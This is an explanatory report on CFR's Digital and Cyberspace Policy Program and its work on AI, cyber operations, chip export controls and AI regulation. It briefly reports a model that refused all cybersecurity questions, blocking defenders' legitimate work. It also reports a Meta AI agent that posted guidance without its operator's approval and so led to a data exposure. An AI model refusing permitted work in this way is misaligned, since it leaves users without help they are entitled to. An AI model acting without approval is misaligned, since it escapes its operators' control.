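# The Council on Foreign Relations' Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program and Its Work on AI

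## What the program is, who works in it and how it came to AI

The Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program is a research program of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign policy organization based in New York with an office in Washington. Adam Segal, a scholar of Chinese technology policy, directs it. The program first worked on cybersecurity and internet governance. Its page on CFR's website, *Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program*, now lists four concerns: attacks on critical infrastructure, the division of the digital world into national or regional systems, rules for artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies, and the changing relationship between governments and technology companies.

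CFR was founded in 1921 and has published the magazine *Foreign Affairs* since 1922. Its *About CFR* page calls it "first and foremost a membership organization", with individual and corporate members, but outsiders mostly know it for its think tank, the David Rockefeller Studies Program, which has more than eighty full-time and adjunct fellows. In *Living Our Values*, CFR states that it "takes no institutional positions on matters of policy". A fellow who argues for tighter limits on chip sales therefore doesn't speak for CFR or its other fellows, who can publicly disagree. CFR also states that it takes no money from foreign governments and no corporate money for research projects, though companies pay for membership.

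CFR has convened task forces since 1995 to seek agreement across party lines on foreign policy questions, according to its *Task Force Program* page. Once a task force starts work, it is independent of CFR and solely responsible for its report. Members endorse the report's "general policy thrust" but "not necessarily every finding and recommendation", according to the standard wording in CFR's *CFR Task Force Report*. A member's signature is therefore weak evidence that they support any particular proposal.

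### From internet governance to AI

The program was running by 2014, when Cyber Dialogue, a Canadian conference, introduced Segal as director of CFR's "Program on Digital and Cyberspace Policy". CFR used the same title for him that October when it launched the program's blog, Net Politics. The launch announcement, *New Blog, Net Politics, Decodes Internet Governance and Cybersecurity*, provides the earliest firm date for the program from CFR's own pages. The program probably had a forerunner, since a profile by his literary agents, the Garamond Agency's *Adam Segal*, describes him as leading a "Cyberconflict and Cybersecurity Initiative" at CFR.

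In his first post on *Net Politics*, Segal announced "a new age of conflict in and through cyberspace". Militaries and intelligence agencies were rushing to build cyber weapons, he wrote, with no agreement on when anyone might use them and little understanding of what the arms race would do to an open internet. Companies hoped to profit from the data that phones, cars and sensors produce, and governments wanted it for purposes ranging from foiling terrorist plots to crushing dissent. Nobody had settled who would govern the internet. Segal thought the usual picture of a "digital cold war" between advocates of United Nations control and defenders of a looser system of companies, engineers, civil society and governments was too simple, because many states moved between the camps from issue to issue. Some American allies wanted change because they feared that Washington would exploit the dominance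 of American companies for intelligence and economic gain.

One of the program's first products was a series of short policy memos called the Cyber Briefs. Segal promised one every two months in *Launch of the Cyber Brief Series*. The political scientist Henry Farrell wrote the first, on why the United States had struggled to promote its preferred norms for cyberspace after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance. Robert Knake, an early contributor to the blog, had been director for cybersecurity policy at the National Security Council from 2011 to 2015. In *Robert Knake Joins the Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program*, Segal credited him with work on the executive order that led to the federal government's standard cybersecurity framework. Another early contributor, David Fidler, was a professor of international law at Indiana University. Segal introduced him in *David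 Fidler Joins the Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program*.

Segal developed this outlook at book length in *The Hacked World Order* (2016). Its subtitle, *How Nations Fight, Trade, Maneuver, and Manipulate in the Digital Age*, is close to a summary of its thesis that rivalry over networks is part of geopolitics as a whole, including trade and propaganda, rather than a specialist matter for engineers. CFR's biography, *Adam Segal*, describes the book's subject as "the increasingly contentious geopolitics of cyberspace".

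Much of this carries over to AI. Segal's 2026 essay *The AI Balance of Power* describes a race between the United States and China in which private laboratories increasingly rival states. The leading companies have the ability to build new models and most of the knowledge of what those models can and cannot do, so governments need them as partners but also have to reckon with them as powers. Allies are again a concern. Segal argues that if Washington politicizes its relationship with the laboratories or oversteps in it, it will slow innovation and erode foreign trust in American technology.

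Other parts carry over less well. The essay has no obvious counterpart to the quarrel over United Nations control of the internet. It also has to begin with doubt about the technology itself, whereas in 2014 people knew roughly what the internet was and argued about who should run it. Many leaders of AI laboratories expect models to keep improving predictably as they grow and train on more data with more processing power. If so, Segal writes, superintelligence, a hypothetical AI better than humans in every field, could arrive within three to five years, though he adds that it "is not a given".

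CFR's descriptions of the program also reflect the change of subject. When CFR launched a database of cyber operations in November 2017, its release, *CFR Tracker Documents Rise in States Sponsoring Cyberattacks*, described the program's task as "keeping the global internet open, secure, and resilient", with no mention of AI. A task force on innovation and national security, which Segal directed, followed in 2019. By 2026 AI was a routine subject. CFR's list of recent cybersecurity pieces includes Gordon Goldstein on the AI company Anthropic's warnings about the next generation of models (June 18) and Connor Martin on rival AI developers who had begun calling for restraint (September 15), alongside Segal on Chinese hacking (September 18).

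### The Cyber Operations Tracker

That 2017 database, the Cyber Operations Tracker, is the program's main contribution of data rather than argument. Segal explained the need for it in *Tracking State-Sponsored Cyber Operations*. Analysts could not tell whether state-sponsored attacks were increasing or whether companies and governments were noticing more of them. They also used different names for the same hackers. Those who hacked the Democratic National Committee were known as APT 28, Fancy Bear, Sofacy, Strontium and half a dozen other names.

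Each entry in CFR's *Cyber Operations Tracker* is either an incident or a "threat actor", meaning a hacking group. Entries must be publicly known, date from 2005 or later, and involve a perpetrator with a suspected link to a state. The tracker covers denial-of-service attacks (flooding a network with traffic until it stops working), espionage, website defacement, data destruction, sabotage of physical processes, and doxing (maliciously publishing private information). It excludes criminal gangs and independent activists because reporting on them is less reliable.

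To build it, the staff merged existing lists, including one by the Center for Strategic and International Studies and one by the security company Kaspersky, and added newer disclosures from the press and security firms. Anyone can submit an incident. To attribute an incident, the staff consider what published reporting suggests about the culprit and whether the attacker's tools and procedures match what is known of a state's preferred methods. CFR acknowledges that attribution is vulnerable to error because hackers plant "false flags" and share code. In 2015, an attack on the French broadcaster TV5 Monde looked like the work of a terrorist group calling itself the Cyber Caliphate, but months later it emerged that French intelligence suspected Russia. Matching methods to states does not fully solve this problem, because a competent imitator's methods would also match.

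At launch the tracker held almost two hundred entries and named sixteen suspected state sponsors. The number of sponsors later reached thirty-four, with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea behind 77 percent of the suspected operations. The current number of entries is less certain. CFR counted seventy-six operations in 2019, and the third-party site Hoaxlines reported nearly twice as many for 2022 in *CFR Cyber Operations Tracker lists 147 operations for 2022*. The launch entries and those two years alone total more than four hundred.

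The 77 percent figure may be skewed because coverage is incomplete. CFR says the data lean toward countries where English is widely spoken or where security companies publish in English, which is why most of the incidents have victims in the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and India. Intelligence agencies and private firms also keep much of what they know to themselves. Operations that nobody exposes in public or reports in English may be missing from the count, and there is no reason to think these omissions are spread evenly across sponsors.

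Evidence from another database suggests how large the language effect can be. *The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database 2.0* (Harry, Entrikin and Lucyshyn, 2026) reports that the American share of the database's recorded events fell from 48.8 to 36.9 percent after news monitoring was added in more than 65 languages. The paper attributes the drop to better coverage, not to a real shift in attacks. It also calls the CFR tracker "ill-suited" to large statistical comparisons because the tracker describes events in prose without a standard coding scheme and favors those of strategic importance. Harry, Entrikin and Lucyshyn have a rival database to promote, with 16,382 events, though about three-quarters of those are the work of criminals, whom CFR deliberately excludes. Still, their objection seems right, and the tracker is more useful for looking up a hacking group than for supporting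 claims about trends.

The Cyber Operations Tracker has also fallen behind schedule. In *New Entries in the CFR Cyber Operations Tracker*, Segal and Grigsby promised an update every quarter. The latest batch in CFR's listing, *New Entries in the CFR Cyber Operations Tracker* (2025), appeared on February 20, 2025 and covered April to June 2024. It added fourteen incidents and six threat actors, and a research associate and an intern oversaw the data collection. CFR edited some old entries as recently as July 31, 2026, so it has not abandoned the site, but the tracker looks more like an archive than a running record. This is a serious gap for anyone interested in AI, because the data stop before the models that now worry Segal existed, and the categories (type of operation, sponsor, victim, government response) don't cover whether the attacker used AI.

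### Writing on cyber operations with AI

The program's fullest argument on that subject is *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report from a yearlong study group that the program ran with CFR's China Strategy Initiative. In it, Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue that China has placed malware in American water, energy, telecommunications and transport systems to gain leverage in peacetime and cause havoc in a war. They think AI makes this more urgent because the newest models can find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can patch them. They add that the same models can harden software at scale, and that the United States leads China in AI "only by months".

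Their strategy has four pillars: seeing Chinese campaigns more clearly, partly by requiring major technology providers to share information; penalizing Beijing, including through offensive cyber operations and sanctions; making networks more resilient; and rebuilding the federal cyber workforce. AI comes up mainly under resilience, where they want defenders to use it to fix software flaws before adversaries can exploit them. Segal's companion article, *The U.S. Is Highly Vulnerable to Cyber Threats From China*, explains that speed matters because models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT 5.5 reduce the time, labor and expertise needed for hacking. As China catches up, the advantage will go to the country that applies such models to defense more quickly. Segal concedes that some of the eighteen recommendations would burden industry and that some risk retaliation.

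Ferren had already argued in June 2026, in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, that recent restrictions on advanced models were undermining American cybersecurity. One of his examples was Anthropic's Fable 5, which had drawn criticism for refusing every question related to cybersecurity and passing users to weaker models. A safeguard that also stops defenders weakens security if defense depends on speed.

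The following November, a wave of outages hit Microsoft 365, airlines, banks and American government networks. On December 2, in the CFR podcast episode *Are Tech Outages a Warning of an AI Pearl Harbor?*, Segal distinguished attacks, which AI had made quicker to prepare and easier to scale, from failures that organizations caused themselves while rushing to patch newly discovered flaws. He put the Microsoft outage among the patching failures and the intrusion at the FBI among the attacks, some of which looked to him like espionage or data theft. He was cautious about naming culprits because identifying them usually takes days or weeks. His account somewhat complicates the report's remedy, since hardening software at scale requires patching at scale, which can itself cause failures.

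AI can also create security gaps without an attacker. *Scaling Intelligence*, a 2026 article from the Council on Foreign Relations, points out that access controls are designed on the assumption that a person is behind every account, although software accounts now outnumber human ones. In March 2026, an AI agent at Meta posted incorrect guidance on an internal forum without its operator's approval. Another employee followed it, and sensitive data was exposed for nearly two hours.

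### Podcasts, explainers and *Foreign Affairs*

Little of this now appears on Net Politics, where it once would have. The outages episode is from *The President's Inbox*, a CFR podcast hosted by the foreign policy scholar James Lindsay. In November 2025 the podcast ran an episode on AI, espionage and influence with Jessica Brandt, another CFR fellow. CFR also publishes explainers on why a single development matters. *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, from April 2026, explains the importance of Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model and give a few dozen organizations a variant for finding unknown flaws in software. *Foreign Affairs* publishes longer essays by CFR scholars and others. It is one of several outlets where those scholars published more than eight hundred pieces in a year, according to CFR's 2026 *Annual Report*. The report also features a book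 by CFR's Sebastian Mallaby on Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

### The staff and the fellows outside the program

The program is small. Its June 2026 staff list names four people, and only one has a job title that mentions AI. Much of CFR's best-known work on AI comes from people elsewhere in the organization.

| Name | Title | Place in CFR |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Segal | Lipman chair in emerging technologies and national security | Director of the program |
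| Jim Baker | Senior fellow for strategic competition | The program |
| Kat Duffy | Senior fellow for digital and cyberspace policy | The program |
| Tony Oweke | Research fellow, artificial intelligence | The program |
| Rush Doshi | Senior fellow for Asia studies | Director of the China Strategy Initiative |
| Chris McGuire | Senior fellow for China and emerging technologies | China Strategy Initiative |
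| Jessica Brandt | Senior fellow for technology and national security | Studies Program |
| Michael Horowitz | Senior fellow for technology and innovation | Studies Program |

Segal was still director in December 2026. He came to CFR from the Union of Concerned Scientists, where he worked on arms control and China, and he has since spent a little over a year at the State Department. His titles changed in the same way as the program's agenda. According to CFR's *CFR Establishes Lipman Chair*, he was a senior fellow for China studies until CFR created an endowed chair in emerging technologies and made him its first holder. The most notable people from earlier years, Knake, Fidler and Alex Grigsby, are no longer on the list. Grigsby was the assistant director and worked on the tracker with Segal.

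Most of the fellows outside the program came from government. McGuire was deputy senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council. He helped write and carry out export controls on semiconductors, which ban sales abroad or require licenses for them, according to *CFR Welcomes Chris McGuire as Senior Fellow for China and Emerging Technologies*. Brandt ran the intelligence community's center on foreign influence operations, including those that use AI, according to *CFR Welcomes Jessica Brandt and Michael Werz as Senior Fellows*. Horowitz was a deputy assistant secretary of defense from 2022 to 2024 and is still a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, according to *CFR Welcomes Michael Horowitz and Prashant Yadav as Senior Fellows*.

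The boundaries between units are loose in practice. In July 2026, Brandt, Segal and a research associate from each of their units published *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, which asked foreign policy experts to predict how AI and its governance will affect the world order by 2035. McGuire and Doshi work mostly on China, and the program's own staff write only part of what CFR publishes on that subject.

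## Competing with China: building strength at home and restricting chips

Segal has argued since at least 2011 that the United States stays ahead of its Asian rivals mainly by inventing more at home. McGuire argues that the U.S. lead in AI depends on keeping advanced chips out of China. The two views are compatible, and Segal accepts some export controls, but they suggest different conclusions about whether to adopt a policy that would slow China and also hurt American companies.

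### Inventing more at home

In *Advantage*, Segal (2011) argued that Asia was gaining in the "hardware" of innovation, meaning research money, engineering students, cheap labor and a growing middle class. The United States led in the "software", meaning the culture, laws and politics that help people turn ideas into products. According to CFR's announcement of the book, he concluded that creating new knowledge does more for national security than defending an existing lead, and that the country should stay open to foreign money, scientists and entrepreneurs. Some of his evidence for Asian weakness is now out of date. For example, he cited plagiarism among Chinese scientists, but in his 2026 essay he credits China with training close to half of the world's top AI researchers.

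Manyika, McRaven and Segal (2019) proposed a budget based on this outlook in *Innovation and National Security*. Manyika, of the consultancy McKinsey, and McRaven, a retired admiral, chaired the task force, and Segal wrote its report. They found that federal spending on research and development had fallen from a little over 1 percent of GDP in 1990 to 0.66 percent in 2016, while Chinese spending had grown by an average of 18 percent a year since 2000. They wanted to raise federal spending to 1.1 percent of GDP, or about $230 billion a year, and to give universities up to $20 billion a year more for five years. They thought companies couldn't fill the gap because basic science is too risky for any one firm.

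The task force also proposed 25,000 undergraduate scholarships and 5,000 graduate fellowships in science and technology, and permanent residence for foreigners who earn advanced technical degrees at American universities. It opposed broad bans on Chinese students. Abroad, it wanted a technology alliance in which friendly countries would agree on how to use and control new technologies.

The report is also the best guide to Segal's view of export controls. He and the task force called them "necessary but secondary" and wanted the government to draw them as narrowly as possible. "Slowing China down is not as effective as outpacing it," they wrote. They approved of tighter controls on Sugon, a supercomputer maker with ties to the Chinese military, but warned that other countries would stop relying on American suppliers once they saw Washington use supply chains for political ends.

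The wording may be partly a compromise among the members, but Segal made similar points elsewhere. Segal (2019), in *Seizing Core Technologies*, described China responding to American restrictions by working harder to develop its own technologies. Segal (2020), in *即将到来的中美技术冷战*, the Chinese translation of a *Foreign Affairs* essay on the coming "tech cold war", wondered whether any country would gain from it and expected a divided world to innovate more slowly, at least at first. These writings all predate the first broad controls on AI chips, in October 2022, so they show his general leaning but not his view of any particular chip sale.

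The task force used Huawei, the Chinese maker of equipment for 5G mobile networks, as its test case. In May 2019 the Trump administration stopped American firms from selling components to Huawei without a license, and a month later Trump agreed to lift some of the restrictions. Manyika and colleagues supported keeping Huawei out of American networks but thought the sales ban was too blunt, because it had hurt American suppliers and encouraged China to make its own semiconductors. Trump's willingness to reverse it had also made the security warnings look like a bargaining position. No American company made the equipment that links phones to cell towers, so Washington had no domestic alternative to offer other countries. The task force proposed loans to help developing countries buy from Ericsson and Nokia, shared inspection standards for allies that kept Huawei, and more radio spectrum for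 5G in the United States.

The task force's precedent for semiconductors was the 1980s, when Japanese competition cut the American share of the market for a common memory chip from 70 to 20 percent. The industry founded a research consortium, Sematech, and the Pentagon's research agency gave it $500 million over five years. Congress went much further in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidizes chip factories and research in the United States. The law fits Segal's position because its benefits don't depend on what China can buy. But by December 2025 it had done little to ease the shortage of the most advanced AI chips, which were still made in Taiwan, as Doshi pointed out that month.

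By 2026 Segal had to adapt his argument to an economy in which most AI funding was private. The federal government invested roughly $3.3 billion in nondefense AI research in fiscal year 2025, while private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal treats Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of AI innovation, whereas the task force had put federal money first. He worries that these companies could cut weaker states off from models or compute in a dispute over taxes or content rules. He proposes a more predictable relationship between the government and the companies.

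According to the same essay, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15 percent, which helps McGuire's case. GPU cluster performance measures how well the chips that train and run AI models work together.

### Keeping chips out of China

McGuire defends controls that he helped write in government. His fullest argument is *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025). He wrote it after Trump announced on December 8 that Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, could sell its H200 chip to China and that the US government would take 25 percent of the revenue.

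Since 2018, the compute needed for a leading AI training run has grown by an average of 4.2 times a year. McGuire thinks that China equals or surpasses the United States in every other part of the AI stack, including data, talent, algorithms and electricity, and that compute is therefore the one advantage Washington has to protect. China can't easily fill its compute shortage with its own chips, because American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment have left its leading manufacturer, SMIC, with a process that Nvidia last used for an AI chip released in 2020. Older American chips matter too, because a developer can link enough of them together to train the most advanced models.

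The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, previously the best chip that American firms could sell to China. At the CFR press briefing *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*, McGuire said more loosely that the H200 was six times better than the best chip available to China. That is an exaggeration if Huawei's chips count. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performed 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, which is similar to the H200 but has slower memory, so the H200 is probably closer to twice as good as Huawei's best chip.

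McGuire's argument about the future is stronger. Huawei's published plans show its 2026 chips with less processing power than the 910C, and no chip that beats the H200 until the last quarter of 2027. He suggests that SMIC is struggling to make advanced chips, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC may have illicitly made most of Huawei's earlier ones. Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and the two companies' plans imply that they will be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027.

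Huawei hopes to make up for weaker chips by producing more of them. To test whether it could, McGuire estimated each company's output, including a high estimate for Huawei that is double the top public ones.

| Year | Huawei chips, median case | Huawei chips, high case | Nvidia chips | Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, high case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | 5% |
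| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | 10.125 million | 2% |

In the high case for 2027, Huawei makes about 40 percent as many chips as Nvidia, but they provide only 2 percent as much total computing power because each chip is much weaker. The result therefore depends heavily on both companies meeting their published plans.

McGuire then considered what would happen if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026. China would gain more compute that year than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the chips equally, each could build a data center almost three times as powerful as the largest then operating. He also expected Chinese cloud companies to start competing abroad. Albergotti (2025) reported in *The biggest fear in the AI race* that executives at American AI laboratories had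 the same worry.

McGuire's figure of three million H200s was a scenario based partly on China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls, and actual sales were slower to start. The Commerce Department's rule of January 13, 2026 capped exports of each chip at half the number shipped to American customers. McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* estimates that the cap would allow about one million H200s, and possibly another million H100s. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* has a similar estimate of 890,000 chips in total. McGuire calculated that one million H200s would raise the compute China installed in 2026 by 250 percent. A month earlier he had said that three million would at least triple it, so he seems to have assumed much lower Chinese production in January.

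In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin writes that by spring, remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested Nvidia had sold no H200s to China. Beijing required its companies to get approval before buying them. In November, House Republicans disclosed that the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, some of them on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. That total is close to the January estimates, but it counts approved sales, not deliveries.

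At the December briefing, Brandt proposed, as a compromise, renting chips to China instead of selling them. Washington could cut off access at any time and negotiate again at each renewal, and customers would find it harder to divert the chips unnoticed. American cloud companies would earn money, as would chip companies. She didn't expect either renting or selling to stop China from building its own industry.

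The fellows also tried to make the best case for the sale. Horowitz suggested that if competition in AI lasts a generation, no single chip matters much. McGuire said the decision would make sense if AI turned out to be overvalued, but that this was hard to reconcile with the rest of the administration's AI policy.

### Whether controls slow China or speed it up

The main objection to McGuire is that controls create the competitor they are meant to hold back. In CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell use Huawei as their example. The company seemed bound to decline after the 2019 restrictions, but by 2024 it had new products with advanced semiconductors, and one of its phones used 33 Chinese components and only five from elsewhere. They call controls a "short-term palliative" and want much more public money for American chip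 research, a position close to Segal's. CSIS's earlier *Balancing the Ledger* was more mixed, finding that controls had restricted China's access to equipment but had also reduced American firms' market share and, with it, their money for research.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, goes further and supports the H200 sales. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* argues that a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market, while sales pay for American research and keep Chinese programmers using Nvidia's software. It also notes that in September 2025 Beijing itself told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips. ITIF repeated the argument in June in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026).

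ITIF also argues that comparing single chips is misleading because Huawei competes by linking many chips into large systems. McGuire's production estimates are a good reply. Even in his high case, Huawei could make fewer than five thousand of its current systems and about six hundred of the next, larger ones by 2027, while Nvidia would make almost three hundred thousand comparable systems. He is less convincing about Beijing's refusal of American chips, which he calls "almost certainly" a negotiating tactic. Doshi thought protecting Chinese chipmakers was part of the reason, and the slow start to H200 sales supports Doshi's view.

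Zongyuan Zoe Liu, a CFR fellow who studies China, argues in *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* (to which Horowitz and McGuire also contributed) that imposing controls and then relaxing them pushed China toward self-reliance and taught it that Washington backs down under pressure. She says China buys chips today to learn from them and intends to do without them later. She is criticizing the sale as much as the controls, and her criticism resembles the task force's complaint about Huawei in 2019.

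Segal's 2019 article shows that China's drive for self-reliance began before the AI chip controls. It is harder to tell whether the controls have sped it up. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, Goujon and Reynolds compare the compute installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. With strict enforcement and no H200 sales, they expect the United States to have seventeen times as much in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly and five times as much if it grows quickly. If Washington instead lets Chinese firms rent compute from American cloud companies, much as Brandt suggested, those figures fall to five and three times, respectively.

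Strict controls do better in both cases if the policy doesn't affect how fast Chinese production grows, but the critics think it does. If strict controls caused the fast growth and growth stayed slow under renting, the lead would be five times under either policy, and Washington would have given up the revenue without gaining a larger lead. That assumption is extreme, since Brandt and Liu both expect Beijing to pursue its own chips whatever Washington does. Horowitz's view that controls "generally buy you time" seems about right.

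### How far behind Chinese models are

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched the leading American ones with far fewer resources. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell took this as evidence that Chinese firms could work around the controls. McGuire emphasizes DeepSeek's own complaints about access to compute, which the company again named as its biggest constraint in the December 2025 technical paper for its V3.2 model. Both points can be true, because a chip shortage pushes engineers to be efficient but still limits what they can build. In 2026 DeepSeek was among the Chinese developers adapting new models to domestic chips, according to Graylin, a technology executive and fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis.

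Graylin estimated in spring 2026 that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had narrowed from 12–14 months to two or three, even as Washington tightened controls. He noted that in April, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, were Chinese. He attributes much of that usage to low prices, so it is weak evidence about capability.

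The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and claimed it was comparable to the best American models. American and British government testers judged it closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, CFR president Froman interviewed McGuire, who estimated an overall gap of six to eight months and conceded that China was not falling further behind. McGuire said K3 showed China becoming more reliant on American technology. According to the White House, Moonshot had trained K3 using banned American chips in Thailand and data from "distillation attacks", in which a company queries a rival's model up to millions of times and trains its own model on the answers.

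The longer estimate is better supported for mid-2026, at least in cyber capabilities, because government testers measured the gap directly. But that estimate doesn't settle the argument over controls. Graylin sees a narrowing gap as a sign that denying China compute doesn't work, while McGuire sees evasion as a reason to enforce the rules better. If the White House is right about Thailand, K3 is weak evidence of what China can do without American chips. But McGuire's argument would be less persuasive if Chinese developers kept pace after Washington had stopped the evasion.

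### Whether Washington can enforce the rules

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, has been under investigation over whether it supplied American compute to Chinese customers.

In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire draws on *New York Times* reporting to explain how Megaspeed got its chips. In late 2023 the Commerce Department banned sales of such chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, ownership of Megaspeed passed from a company owned by Alice Huang to a new one in Singapore, and four days later Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and bought chips, which it could do without a license because it was Singaporean on paper. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal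 "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

At a Senate hearing on December 3, Jensen Huang said he had probably learned around 2025 that smugglers might be taking some Nvidia chips to China. He said he hadn't known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips. McGuire calls the affair "a massive compliance failure" at a minimum, and he mainly criticizes the hearings for not establishing how many chips were diverted.

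The administration had already responded with a new rule on November 16. Exporters now need a license to send AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Chinese firms may no longer rent large quantities of the chips they can't buy, which leaves little room for Brandt's compromise. The rule also revives restrictions meant to stop Chinese shell companies from having chips made at TSMC and Samsung. McGuire welcomed the rule but noted that American rules still allow chip sales to Chinese firms inside the United States.

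The rule may not last. In CFR's *The U.S.-China AI Race Is About Much More than Nvidia*, Connor Martin notes that the Commerce Department, which administers export controls, publicly attributed the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Trump has said that Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hold "two different views" and declined to choose between them. Martin wants the administration to keep the rule and consider revoking its earlier approvals of sales to China.

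McGuire had called the January rule unenforceable because it relies on promises the government can't check. Sellers must certify, for instance, that Chinese buyers will keep the chips from the military, even when the likely buyers have military ties. He concluded that a complete ban would be simpler. The Megaspeed case is also a problem for that conclusion, because the sales took place while a ban was in force.

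Controls on chipmaking equipment look easier to enforce than controls on chips. Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell, who doubt that chip controls can work for long, point out that chips are small and easy to hide, while the machines that make them are heavy, few in number and hard to install. McGuire considers the equipment controls the foundation of the policy. He expects Congress to strengthen them by the end of 2026 with the MATCH Act, which would ban exports to China of a type of chipmaking machine from ASML, a Dutch company. Horowitz worries that the Netherlands and Japan will be less willing to withhold such equipment if Washington allows chip sales to China.

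## Rules for AI: domestic regulation, international agreements and military use

Chip controls limit who can get the hardware for advanced AI. Kat Duffy, one of the program's four staff members, writes about the rules for companies that already have it. In an early 2024 interview on Lindsay's podcast, summarized in CFR's *The President's Inbox Recap*, she said China had imposed strong oversight on AI systems and models, Europe had built its rules around rights and risks, and the United States had mostly left companies alone. The U.S. approach worried her because "corporate governance is designed to manage investor risk", which may conflict with protecting society. She rejected the idea that guardrails come at the expense of innovation, arguing that limits can also push developers to be creative and waste less.

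President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Duffy still thought the private sector was driving American AI governance, and Congress had passed no significant AI law. She also expected trouble if the Supreme Court dropped the Chevron doctrine, under which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges would then decide how old laws applied to new technology, and she thought they would be even slower than Congress. The Court dropped the doctrine in June 2024, and Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

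Trump's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. Seven CFR experts, including Brandt and Duffy, assessed it in *The Opportunities and Risks of Trump’s AI Action Plan*. One of Duffy's criticisms was that the plan treats other countries mainly as markets to capture. *The New US AI Action Plan’s Missed Opportunity*, from the taxpayers' group NTU, repeats this criticism and adds that the approach could alienate the governments and publics that Washington wants in its "AI alliance". Segal similarly worries about foreign trust in American technology.

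### Deepfakes and elections

Duffy's work on elections includes an example of company rules failing. In late 2023, a CFR podcast with Duffy as a guest warned that AI-aided disinformation in the next year's elections could be especially dangerous in countries such as India and Mexico, where democracy was already weakening. During Indonesia's 2024 presidential campaign, Duffy described how the leading candidate, Prabowo Subianto, had used AI to change his image from alleged human rights abuser to "cuddly grandpa". Prabowo did so even though AI companies' global policies prohibited electoral uses.

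Prabowo won, though it is hard to say how much the images helped. His case differs from the usual worry about deepfakes because nobody was impersonating him. A law against faked images of politicians wouldn't have covered a flattering cartoon that the candidate wanted voters to see.

The First Amendment makes such laws difficult to write in the United States. Duffy compared an obvious AI parody with a fake explicit image of a female politician. Both use the same technology, so a law has to distinguish them by their content and purpose. She also thought the United States might be the only country whose government doubted it could talk to social media companies about false material. The Supreme Court was then considering that question in *Murthy v. Missouri*, but did not resolve it because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue.

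### A design for an American AI regulator

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI. It would be patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that oversees stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for selling in the United States. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan developed with Bessent's involvement.

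*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Duffy, argues that the regulator's form matters less than its funding and access to models. Nguyen, a CFR fellow outside the program, was chief AI officer at the National Security Agency. Tabassi, now at the Brookings Institution, was chief AI adviser at NIST, the federal standards agency.

Nguyen and colleagues want to split the work into three parts with separate funding. Only funders outside the AI industry would pay for the specifications that define a "safe" or "tested" model. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools. Independent institutions would run the evaluations. These might include the RAND Corporation, which has experience with classified research, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which has expertise in civil rights. The proposal is meant to avoid repeating the failure of credit-rating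 agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies issuing securities paid for their own ratings.

Companies currently decide which models outsiders may test, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. The proposal would tie several years of funding to several years of access, including to unreleased internal models, so that a company couldn't quietly withdraw either.

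The body would also become a target for spies, because it would have early access to every leading laboratory's models and its tests could reveal military secrets. Nguyen and colleagues would let a small group with security clearances use intelligence to improve the tests, but not write them. The public would see ratings and the company would see confidential findings, while the government would classify the details of dangerous capabilities.

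Finding staff may be harder, since most people who can test frontier models work for the companies that make them. The proposal includes stable careers, conflict-of-interest rules and scholarships in exchange for public service, to keep evaluators from treating the job as a step toward one at an AI lab. But it also asks companies to lend technical staff to build the shared tools, which would give the companies some influence over how their own models are tested.

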